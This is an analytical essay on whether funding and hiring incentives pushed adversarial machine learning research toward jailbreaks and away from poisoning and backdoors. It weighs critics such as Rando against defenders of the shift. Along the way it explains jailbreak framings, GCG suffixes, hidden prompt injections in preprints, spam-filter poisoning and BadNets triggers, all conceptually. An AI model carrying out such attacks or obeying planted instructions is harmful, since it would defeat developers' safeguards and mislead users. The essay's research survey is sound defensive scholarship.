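# Whether funding and hiring incentives distorted adversarial machine learning research priorities

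## The branches of adversarial machine learning and what distortion would mean

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and how to build systems that resist such attacks. It began a little over twenty years ago with spam filters, spent most of the 2010s on image classifiers, and since 2022 has turned largely to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the recent work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Over the same years, AI developers and funders concerned with AI safety put more money, prizes and jobs into the field. Critics think these rewards drew researchers away from older problems, such as tampering with training data, while others think they drew researchers to the areas where deployed systems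 were at risk. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of the attacks and a clear definition of what it would mean for incentives to distort research priorities.

### Five kinds of attack

Attacks differ in when they happen and who can carry them out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model's life into learning, when training fixes its behavior, and inference, when people use it. An attacker who intervenes during learning changes the model itself, while an attacker at inference usually changes only its inputs. Researchers state such assumptions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

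An **adversarial example** is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a classifier f labeled correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the change r with the smallest size ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and x + r was still a valid image. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimizer. In one set of pictures, the altered versions looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network labeled all of them ostriches. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other settings or other training images, so an attacker can sometimes develop the attack on a substitute model. The attack happens at inference, and anyone who can give the model an input can try it.

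A **jailbreak** also happens at inference, and the attacker is the user, who gets around the developer's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse). The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave a well-known example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A chatbot that refuses a plain request for dangerous instructions may comply when the user says that their mother used to read them a napalm recipe at bedtime. This attack requires no knowledge of machine learning. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many or all of the forbidden requests in a set.

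In a **prompt injection**, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process for somebody else. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 academic preprints containing text such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW ONLY" in white or microscopic type. The attackers were the researchers who wrote the preprints, and the victim would be a journal or conference whose reviewer pasted the paper into a chatbot. The attack can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, but in Lin's test the hidden text had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the attack early on against Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and it has since spread to the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and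 Acharya, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. These are attempts, and their number is weak evidence of how many succeeded.

In **data poisoning**, the attacker tampers with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how an outsider could do this just by sending email. SpamBayes, the filter they studied, scored each word by how often it appeared in spam compared with legitimate mail, and its owners periodically retrained it on the mail they received. The attacker sends messages containing an English dictionary of 98,568 words. When the filter is trained on these messages as spam, it learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and keeps legitimate mail out of the inbox. About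 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 (1%) made the filter useless, though the messages were long. At 2% of the training set, they contained about seven times as many words as all the other messages combined. A contractor who wanted a customer to miss rival bids could use a narrower version, filling the spam with the competitors' names and products.

A **backdoor** is hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs that lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on normal images but classified a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The attacker in their threat model is whoever trains or supplies the model. A buyer who tests the model on held-out images sees good results and accepts it. Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor: after the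 team adapted the network to Swedish signs, accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Backdoors overlap with poisoning because an attacker can plant one with poisoned data, but a malicious supplier can also set the model's parameters directly. The attacker needs access once to plant the behavior and again to present the trigger.

In the other cases in this list, somebody makes a system fail the people who rely on it. A successful jailbreak gives the user what they asked for, and it counts as a failure because the output crosses a line that the system's owner drew. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds a category for this. Older attacks targeted a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data, and the taxonomy adds "misuse enablement"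 as a further goal for attacks on generative AI. The harm can be real, but where an output counts as harmful because it is classed that way under a developer's policy or risk framework, the harm is developer-defined. The company that defines it may also be paying the people who look for it.

### From spam filters to language models

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004 and calls it a misconception that it began in 2014, the date many papers give, when deep learning researchers took up adversarial examples. The 2004 work showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter. Spammers were doing the same thing by hand, misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the message inside an attached image. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and the spammers added visual noise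 to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system for recognizing computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. The attackers in this period had obvious motives, and most of the researchers worked in computer security.

In the image period that followed, problems were better defined but involved fewer real attackers. A typical task let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and then counted the classifier's mistakes, so anyone could compare two defenses. Researchers could also aim for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit changes a model's output. But the threat studied was often a stand-in for a real one. Carlini's talk shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels guacamole with 99% confidence after an invisible change, and Carlini concedes that "no one is going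 to turn cats into guacamole". The picture mattered because it exposed a weakness that seemed to affect all such models and that remains after thousands of papers.

The field shifted again after ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that adversarial research on language models is not making progress, lists what changed. "Harmful" has no formal definition. Attackers can type anything, so there is no natural limit like the 8/255 bound. Human experts often find better attacks than automated search does, and developers change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. The paper also records the opposite view, that the problems look harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. According to Vassilev and colleagues, predictive systems such as classifiers still accounted for most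 industrial uses of AI as of March 2025, which complicates the story that research simply followed deployment.

Industry researchers worked on adversarial machine learning before jailbreaks existed. "Intriguing properties of neural networks", the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, had co-authors from Google and Facebook as well as from universities. The variety of sponsors has since grown. Government programs fund university groups and run institutes that test models. Philanthropic foundations, some of them chiefly worried about catastrophic risks from AI, make grants. AI developers hire researchers, control access to their models and offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report a specified kind of flaw. Startups sell testing and protection to companies that use AI, and they recruit from the same small pool of people.

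### When a shift becomes a distortion

Incentives would have distorted research priorities if they made the allocation of research effort worse than a feasible alternative, by some stated standard of value. A change of topic is not enough to show this. Researchers moved from studying spam filters to studying image classifiers as image classifiers became good and widely used, and a healthy field may do the same.

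Considering only feasible alternatives excludes more research than one might expect. A rigorous poisoning experiment on a leading language model can require training the model from scratch, and Rando and colleagues put the cost of a single run in the millions of dollars. A university group without that money could not have chosen a full-scale poisoning paper over a jailbreak paper, though it might have chosen a poisoning paper on a small model.

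As for the standard of value, Rando and colleagues name two good reasons to do adversarial research: to study real security weaknesses and to advance scientific understanding. They want each paper to say which one it serves. The first reason needs splitting by time, because protecting the systems people use today and protecting the systems of ten years from now can call for different work. That leaves three standards:

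- **Harm averted in systems now in use.** The cat and the guacamole score close to nothing here. A method for catching hidden instructions in web pages scores well.
- **Harm averted in future systems.** Work on a weak model can count for a lot if the flaw will persist in models with more power to do damage, and for nothing if the next generation removes it.
- **Scientific understanding.** The cat does very well. A clever jailbreak of a closed model that its developer patches a week later, leaving nobody able to repeat the result, does badly even if it prevented some harm.

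Economists have studied the same problem in industry. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) argues that the direction of innovation can be "systematically distorted" when, among other things, it has externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. This could apply to adversarial machine learning. A developer has reason to pay someone who reports a jailbreak to it, because the report solves the developer's own problem. But finding poisoned data in a public dataset protects every company that trains on it, so each company would prefer that another one paid for the work.

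A small example shows how the standard and the alternative work together. Suppose ten researchers each have one year to spend on either of two topics. The numbers in the table are invented and show the value added by each successive researcher-year, which falls because the first researchers take the best problems. For simplicity, jailbreak work has the same value by both standards.

| Invented value of each successive researcher-year | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
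|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, by either standard | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Poisoning, by harm averted in future systems | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Poisoning, by harm averted in systems now in use | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For future systems, the best split is six researchers on jailbreaks and four on poisoning, for a total value of 136. The last person on each topic adds 10, and moving anyone either way lowers the total. Jailbreaks are therefore rightly the more popular topic. But if the actual split is eight and two, the total drops to 129 and jailbreaks are overcrowded, because the eighth jailbreak researcher adds 6 where a third person on poisoning would add 11. Detecting this requires comparing what one more researcher would add to each topic. A comparison of averages would miss it, since the average year of jailbreak research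 is still worth 13, more than the 11 that the next year of poisoning research would add.

The eight-two split can also hold without any sponsor pushing for it. Suppose everyone working on a topic gets an equal share of the credit it yields. The eight jailbreak researchers get 13 each. One who switched to poisoning would share with two others and get 12, so nobody switches. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) reaches a related conclusion about competing firms: the market puts too many resources into high-return areas, even though those areas also have high value to society. It is a guess that scientific credit divides this way. If it does, we should expect some crowding into a hot topic with or without outside money, and critics of the funders have to show that the money made it worse.

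The same eight-two split is the best available when judged by harm averted in systems now in use. A third person on poisoning would add 5, less than the 6 from the eighth person on jailbreaks. Only the standard has changed, not the assignment of researchers or the difficulty of the problems. The invented numbers happen to favor poisoning work when the standard is harm averted in future systems. Someone who expects later models to give real help to a would-be weapon maker would assign higher values to jailbreak work on that standard, and could reach the opposite verdict.

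So the two sides can disagree about values and still have plenty of facts to settle. They part on these:

- **What was rewarded.** Did grants, bounties and jobs favor jailbreaks over other attacks, and whose definition of harm did they use?
- **What researchers published.** Did work on poisoning, backdoors and robustness shrink, or did it grow more slowly than work on jailbreaks?
- **How serious and how tractable the neglected topics were.** In the terms of the table, how high do their rows start, and how fast do they fall?
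- **Whether researchers lost independence.** Could people who took a developer's money, or needed access to its models, still choose their own questions and publish unwelcome answers?
- **What caused the shift.** Money is one candidate. Another is the lamppost effect, the tendency to search where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likeliest or matters most. Trying a jailbreak takes little more than a chat window.

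## The case that incentives pulled the field toward jailbreaks

Critics argue that incentives favor jailbreak research because a new jailbreak takes little time to produce and yields a number that makes a good headline, such as success on 90% of forbidden requests. AI developers want to know how their safeguards fail, so people who can find jailbreaks also win prizes and job offers. As a result, they say, papers multiply, but most are small variations on earlier ones and add little to the field's understanding. The same incentives draw researchers away from problems they might have solved, such as detecting poisoned data or proving a guarantee, because that work may take two years and yield nothing.

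This argument combines claims from different sources. Researchers who work on jailbreaks have argued for the middle steps, about repetitive papers and flattering numbers. The claims about money come mostly from people writing about AI safety in general.

### Rando's complaint

Javier Rando, who has written jailbreak papers himself, made the case most bluntly in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a blog post presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. He does not object to the first jailbreaks, which showed that rephrasing a request could get past a model's refusal, which he treats as a security feature. He also counts some later methods as new, such as GCG, which automatically searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to a request, and often works on other models too. But he thinks academics then turned jailbreaks into "a new sort of ImageNet competition",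 a reference to the labeled photographs on which research groups competed for years to raise their accuracy scores. In the typical paper he describes, everyone already knows that some models are vulnerable to method X, and the paper shows that a variant of X succeeds 5% more often. The variant is usually another fictional scenario for the model to play along with.

His one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on taste is that researchers who test a defense still use the original GCG, even though others have published improved versions. If the improvements helped much in finding weaknesses, testers would probably have switched.

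Rando's model of a healthier field is the research on buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program receives more data than its allotted memory can hold, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory, which can let an attacker take control. After the classic paper on the technique, "Smashing The Stack for Fun and Profit", the contributions that mattered were new kinds of exploit, such as redirecting a program to code already in its memory, and defenses, such as placing a known value next to the vulnerable memory to reveal an overwrite. Academics did not write hundreds of papers on individual overflows. People kept finding these in very large numbers, but they reported them to software makers without writing a paper about each one. The analogy seems fair. If jailbreaks followed the same pattern, bug bounties could take repetitive work out of the literature, which is an odd implication for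 the argument about money.

For a jailbreak paper at a main conference, Rando's test is roughly this:

- It breaks a model or defense that is supposed to be robust, using requests that the relevant policy really forbids.
- It doesn't rework a known weakness. A new encoding or a new story fails the test, and so does a small change that gets past a patch, since researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.
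- Otherwise, it explores a new threat model, for example attacks on agents (models that take actions, such as sending email) or on models that handle images and text together.

Without a very good reason, he thinks, researchers should choose another topic.

Rando also records objections from colleagues. One is that people judge the impact of their own work badly, so reviewers have to help. He accepts this. Another is that incremental work on jailbreaks trains people and builds a community, which may eventually produce a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would prefer the same people to learn on problems where one more researcher makes a bigger difference. A claim of distortion depends on comparing what one more researcher would add to each problem. Rando gives his judgment on this but doesn't try to measure it.

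The best-supported objection is that AI systems are getting harder to break. Rando concedes that they are, in practice, and attributes most of the gain to closed systems with many components. He adds that attackers have broken every system in some way, and that closed systems make it harder for outsiders to learn why a defense works. Data from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supports both sides. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, using an already public attack, and over seven hours for a model released six months later. As of December 2025, the team had broken every model it had tried. Davies credits the improvement to targeted investment, such as in separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges. More capable models were only slightly more robust.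 The protection was also narrow. On a single model, the team needed about five hours for requests related to biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

These figures qualify the first step in the critics' argument. A jailbreak is quick to produce when the target is lightly guarded, but specialists already needed most of a day to produce one for the requests that developers guard most heavily. Work on those harder targets is closer to what Rando wants to see.

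### A number that is easy to raise

Jailbreak papers usually emphasize the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which the method gets the model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions researchers draw from these rates rest on poor measurements or on comparisons between rates that aren't comparable. For example, suppose a method has a 10% chance of working on each attempt. A team that tries each request once will report a success rate of about 10%, while a team that makes ten independent attempts per request, and counts the request as broken if any of them works, will report about 65%.

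Researchers also define a successful attack in different ways. Many use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues point out that judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of an ICML workshop talk, contains a related complaint. Developers have moved away from judgmental refusals, so a model may answer a request that it was supposed to refuse under an older benchmark, and the answer is counted as a successful attack. The speaker thought that optimized attacks had taken over "a disproportionate part of the literature" without enough thought about whether the jailbreaks they find matter, and that researchers had mostly ignored attackers who simply keep the conversation going.

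Some errors understate the threat. Many attacks have adjustable settings, and a paper may report results for only one of them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of attack on three target models and found that the share of requests that at least one setting could break was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the success rate of the best single setting. The paper calls for the field to give up "headline-driven evaluation", which seems to mean relying on a single headline figure. The idea that newspaper headlines also influence what people study is conjecture.

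Pursuing high success rates may not lead researchers to the attacks that help defenders most. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, using ten kinds of attack on a small open model, Llama-3-8B. For each kind, they built a defense by putting examples of the attack into the model's prompt, then measured how much safer the model became. They ranked the attacks by this improvement and by success rate on the undefended model, and found a rank correlation of only 0.215, where 1 is perfect agreement. Automatically optimized suffixes, the family that includes GCG, had the highest success rate but ranked seventh for usefulness, while role-play ranked second despite a success rate of zero.

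With only ten attacks, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. It is therefore weak evidence that success rates mislead, but a better reason not to assume they are reliable. The result also slightly weakens Rando's complaint, since role-play is the genre he is most tired of. But he objects to the fiftieth role-play paper, and testing each attack on its own can't show what the fiftieth adds. Zhou and colleagues propose a measure that could. They imagine a defender adding attacks one at a time, record how much safety improves with each addition, and average each attack's gain over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide credit among members of a team. An attack that exposes the same weakness as several others gets little credit, however often it succeeds.

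*Toward Meaningful Progress in Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* (Schwinn et al., 2025) blames the slow progress of earlier robustness research largely on a narrow focus on benchmark scores, without rigorous evaluation. Researchers proposed a defense and reported a good score, and later tests showed that it had worked mainly because nobody had yet attacked it properly. Third parties could help by re-testing published defenses, but Schwinn and colleagues expect many researchers to lack the resources or the incentive. Re-testing someone else's defense can take months, and if the defense holds up, the tester may have nothing new to publish.

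*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, looking for nine common pitfalls, such as failing to specify which version of a model the researchers used. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. But only about half of them studied the security of language models themselves. The rest used language models for other security tasks, and work on finding and repairing software vulnerabilities had the highest average rates of pitfalls. The review gives good reason to worry about standards in a fast-growing area, but no reason to think that jailbreak papers are unusually careless.

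### Who blames money

None of the critics discussed so far blames a funder or an employer. Rando and Carlini, two of the 2026 position paper's four authors, list Anthropic as their affiliation, so some of the criticism comes from inside a company that develops these models. Schwinn and colleagues treat academia as free of commercial constraints, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial money has captured it.

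The most detailed account of incentives in this literature concerns academic publishing. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, explains why attacks of all kinds are easier to publish than defenses. An attack paper only has to show that a failure exists on one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much less useful. Each new model also gives attackers something new to break. Academics can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but securing a deployed product may require engineering that only its manufacturer can do.

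This plausibly explains why attack papers multiply, even without outside money. But it doesn't explain the focus on jailbreaks in particular, since poisoning attacks have most of the same advantages over defenses against poisoning. Zhang's own example of a surge after the release of the GPT models is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. To explain why jailbreaks attracted more research than other attacks, we need a factor that differs between attacks, such as the cost of an experiment or the rewards on offer.

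*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) makes the claim about money and hiring explicitly, though its subject is the neglect of two other risks, addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through relying on them. They give five reasons why AI safety research concentrates on certain harms. The first four are that companies have to comply with regulations, that they want products customers trust, that some harms are easier to identify, and that researchers under pressure to publish pick "low-hanging fruits". The fifth is what they call academic research capture: industry has the money and computing power, it uses very high pay to hire talent away from universities, and the academics who remain follow its agenda.

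That is close to what critics of adversarial machine learning have in mind, but Chalkidis and Søgaard say in a footnote that the list rests heavily on their own perception and that others still need to study these effects. They also suggest that a lack of shared data can prevent academics from doing some work on harmful content and malicious use. If so, industry's dominance may be holding back academic research on some of the harms that jailbreaks can enable.

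Others make related claims about companies' own research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defense academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. The paper says that corporate research favors work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, over problems that appear in use, such as bias. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) says that companies may avoid studying or publicizing findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. A company with this motive would have reason to pay for private testing, to find jailbreaks before release, but it would hardly want many jailbreaks published, because they make its product look bad. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, add that safety evaluations shape which research is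 "fundable and publishable", but they don't test this claim.

The claim that money moved adversarial machine learning toward jailbreaks is an inference from a general claim about industry's influence on AI research and the observation that developers have a use for jailbreaks. None of these works identifies a researcher who changed topics after receiving a grant, a bounty or a job offer. The inference has some plausibility, because a graduate student who can see that developers hire people who break their models has a reason to learn how, even if no sponsor mentions a topic. But a student who only wanted an easy first paper might make the same choice, and the critics' evidence doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

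### Whether other problems would reward the effort

The last step in the argument is that slower problems lose researchers. Even if they do, this harms the field only if those researchers would have achieved more on those problems. Rando and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in their 2026 position paper. They think the trouble lies largely in the problems themselves, and argue that adversarial problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of the image period.

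Attacks on language models are harder to optimize than attacks on image classifiers. With an image, a researcher can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, change all the pixels in the most damaging direction, and repeat. This comes close to finding the worst image within the allowed amount of change. Text comes in separate units, so it can't be changed by tiny amounts, and harmfulness can't be calculated in the same way. Researchers instead choose a substitute goal, such as making the reply begin with a phrase of agreement, and search for inputs that achieve it. The search is inefficient, and when it fails, it is hard to tell whether the defense is strong or the search was poor.

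Without an agreed limit on the attacker or an agreed definition of harm, defenders can't prove guarantees, so they train models against known attacks or add filters. Evaluations can overstate how well these defenses work. A defense that filters outputs in roughly the same way that the judge scores them can get a nearly perfect score while missing harmful outputs that the judge also misses.

Rando and colleagues break the three complaints into seven difficulties: defining success, setting bounds on attacks, delimiting the training data, searching for strong attacks, building principled defenses, measuring harm and usefulness, and reproducing results. They mark which ones affect each of six research areas.

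| Research area | Question studied | Difficulties marked, out of seven | Difficulties not marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Can a user get forbidden content? | 6 | Delimiting data |
| Models that resist fine-tuning | Does a model stay safe when an attacker trains it further? | 5 | Delimiting data, reproducing results |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Can tampered training data change behavior? | 7 | None |
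| Prompt injection | Can hidden instructions redirect a model? | 6 | Delimiting data |
| Membership inference | Was this text in the training data? | 3 | Bounding attacks, searching for attacks, principled defenses, measuring harm and usefulness |
| Unlearning | Can a developer remove knowledge from a model? | 6 | Reproducing results |

Poisoning and backdoors, the topics critics most often describe as neglected, are the only ones with all seven. Some of the reasons are specific to language models. Developers train a model in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. In the BadNets experiment with street signs, the attack succeeded if the model gave a wrong label. An attacker who poisons a chatbot may want it to spread misinformation whenever a trigger appears. That goal is harder to specify, and the developer is also training the model not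 to spread misinformation. Experiments on leading models cost more than most academics can pay.

This weakens the case for simply moving people from jailbreaks to poisoning. But the table only counts difficulties. It doesn't measure how severe each one is or how much the field would gain by overcoming it. A topic with seven difficulties and few researchers may still offer a better next project than one with six difficulties and many researchers. That depends on how serious poisoning is and how much a modest experiment can reveal, and the position paper wasn't written to settle either question.

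Some expert opinion also weighs against moving people toward theory. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, respondents favored concrete interventions in specific areas over abstract theoretical frameworks. They gave the highest priority to practical evaluation, monitoring and forecasting. The question was about near-term progress, and the organizers say the small sample limited what they could learn about some topics. Still, the results challenge the assumption that extra people should obviously go into slow, theoretical work.

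The critics mostly recommend changing how researchers choose and state problems. Schwinn and colleagues want objectives that are simpler, reproducible and easier to measure, and they object to chasing high success rates on proprietary models that outsiders can't inspect. Rando and colleagues would hold security papers and scientific papers to different standards. They think an attack on a vaguely defined target can be worth publishing for security when the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they want narrow, formal problems, like the old limit on changes to pixels. A jailbreak problem could meet this standard if, for instance, the attacker could add only a fixed number of words before a request. Researchers could therefore follow this advice while still studying jailbreaks, and switching to poisoning would not satisfy it if they reported success rates on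 a poorly specified attack.

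## The case that incentives followed the risks of deployed systems

Supporters of the field's turn to language models argue that a typical paper in the 2010s defended an image classifier against an attacker who could make small changes to every pixel and knew the model's inner workings, when almost nobody like that was attacking real systems. More than a billion people now use AI, and anyone who can type can try to misuse a chatbot. If money and jobs drew researchers from the old problem to the new one, the shift brought their work closer to where people could get hurt, even if many of the resulting papers were repetitive.

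### Attackers who hardly existed

Complaints about unrealistic attackers predate ChatGPT, and some came from industry. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had five authors, four of whom worked at Google. In it, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues examined papers that proposed defenses against small changes to images. Well over fifty used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker is given a randomly drawn image and can change it only up to a fixed limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face such a limit, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker has to achieve.

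| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Change a given input but keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit anything that looks or sounds ordinary | Getting a banned person past a face recognition camera while guards watch |
| Submit anything that carries a certain payload | Sending spam or malware |
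| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the match will tolerate the poorer picture. In many of the cases Gilmer and colleagues considered, a subtler change would help the attacker, but they found no compelling case in which the attacker needed the change to be impossible to notice.

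Gilmer and colleagues were most critical of the most popular example, a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. A person who wanted to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so carmakers already have to build cars that cope with a missing sign. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that researchers who claim a security motive should be able to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who faces the limits assumed in their research. Jailbreak research easily meets that standard, since its attacker is an ordinary user who can type whatever they like.

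Four years later, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. Gradients show which small changes to an input would most increase a model's error. The team then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks that security experts had known about for decades.

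This is suggestive, but the way the pages reached the team favors the conclusion. A highly successful gradient attack would have made the detector confident that a fake page was genuine, so the page would not have been among the uncertain cases the team examined. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

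Apruzzese and colleagues argue more generally that real attackers choose the cheapest way to get what they want, whereas researchers usually measured the cost of an attack by the number of queries it sent to the model. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise, so counting queries left out the main thing their attacks required, which was people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

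*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack to show how much such papers can assume. The target was a system that flags hospital staff who open patient records without good reason. The attack paper assumes that the attacker, a doctor or nurse, knows the detector's internals and at least 30% of the week's record requests, or about 24,700. A physician who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140. To get the assumed access, the attacker would probably need help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the detector altogether.

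Practitioners seem to have shared these doubts. *Machine Learning Security in Industry (2022)*, a survey of people who work with machine learning, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning systems were less common than other security incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues say that security teams had not prioritized defenses against adversarial attacks because the attackers they saw used simple tactics.

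But the complaint doesn't apply to all of the older field. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some of the work on spam, malware and network intrusion, where attackers have obvious motives. Researchers also continue to find practical targets. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System (2025)* covers adversarial attacks on a deployed detector, and considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one instead of computing gradients. A version of the attack is therefore possible without the mathematics that supposedly makes it unrealistic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS (2026)*, however, argues that gradient attacks remain impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can't inspect the model or freely query it. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real attackers, so it adds no new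 evidence on that point.

### Whether a real problem is a better problem

Rando and colleagues give the supporters' view as the first alternative to their own pessimism. On this view, the limit on changes to pixels was always a stand-in. It was hard enough to drive research, and it set a minimum standard, because a classifier that fails when the changes are invisible can't be safe against an attacker with more freedom. Researchers could have set similar exercises for language models, but they mostly chose to study attackers without artificial limits. The problems therefore look harder partly because researchers stopped simplifying them.

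Rando and colleagues reply that relevance doesn't guarantee progress. They see little hope of solving the broader problems if researchers can't solve narrow, precisely defined ones, such as robustness to tiny changes in an image.

Some researchers think jailbreaks are an easier problem than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" without ever giving a cat that label, while a chatbot only has to avoid giving certain instructions to anyone. Rando and colleagues answer that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, and can ask for it in pieces that each look harmless.

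The reply is persuasive about scientific understanding but less so about security, where imperfect protection can be valuable. Rando and colleagues allow that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think that protection against the worst attacks has barely improved. How much this matters depends on the harm. A safeguard that stops 99 of every 100 attempts would help a lot against mass-produced scams, which need many successes to be profitable. It would help less if one patient person could do enormous damage, because that person can keep trying. The supporters' case therefore depends on how serious the risks from deployed models are and how much the safeguards now hinder a determined attacker.

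### What developers are guarding against

Biology is the clearest example of developers acting on a serious risk. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because, after their own tests, they could not rule out that the models would help somebody make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring among these precautions, which were not prompted by an attack.

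Independent testing gives some reason for the precautions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The safeguards are meant to stop models from giving this kind of help, although a feasible plan is still far from a weapon.

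The stakes in computer security have risen since then. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports results for the two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Both models found and exploited a route through the network, even though it has no deliberately planted way in. The results show why somebody might want to get past the models' cyber safeguards, but not what a member of the public could get the models to do, because the institute tested versions with those safeguards switched off.

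In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had bypassed the safeguards on its model Claude and used it in a spying campaign. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Jailbreak research that considers such attackers is arguably more realistic than the earlier research on stop sign attacks.

Other serious misuse involves open-weight models rather than jailbreaks of a company's chatbot. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so a user can retrain it or remove its safeguards without tricking it.

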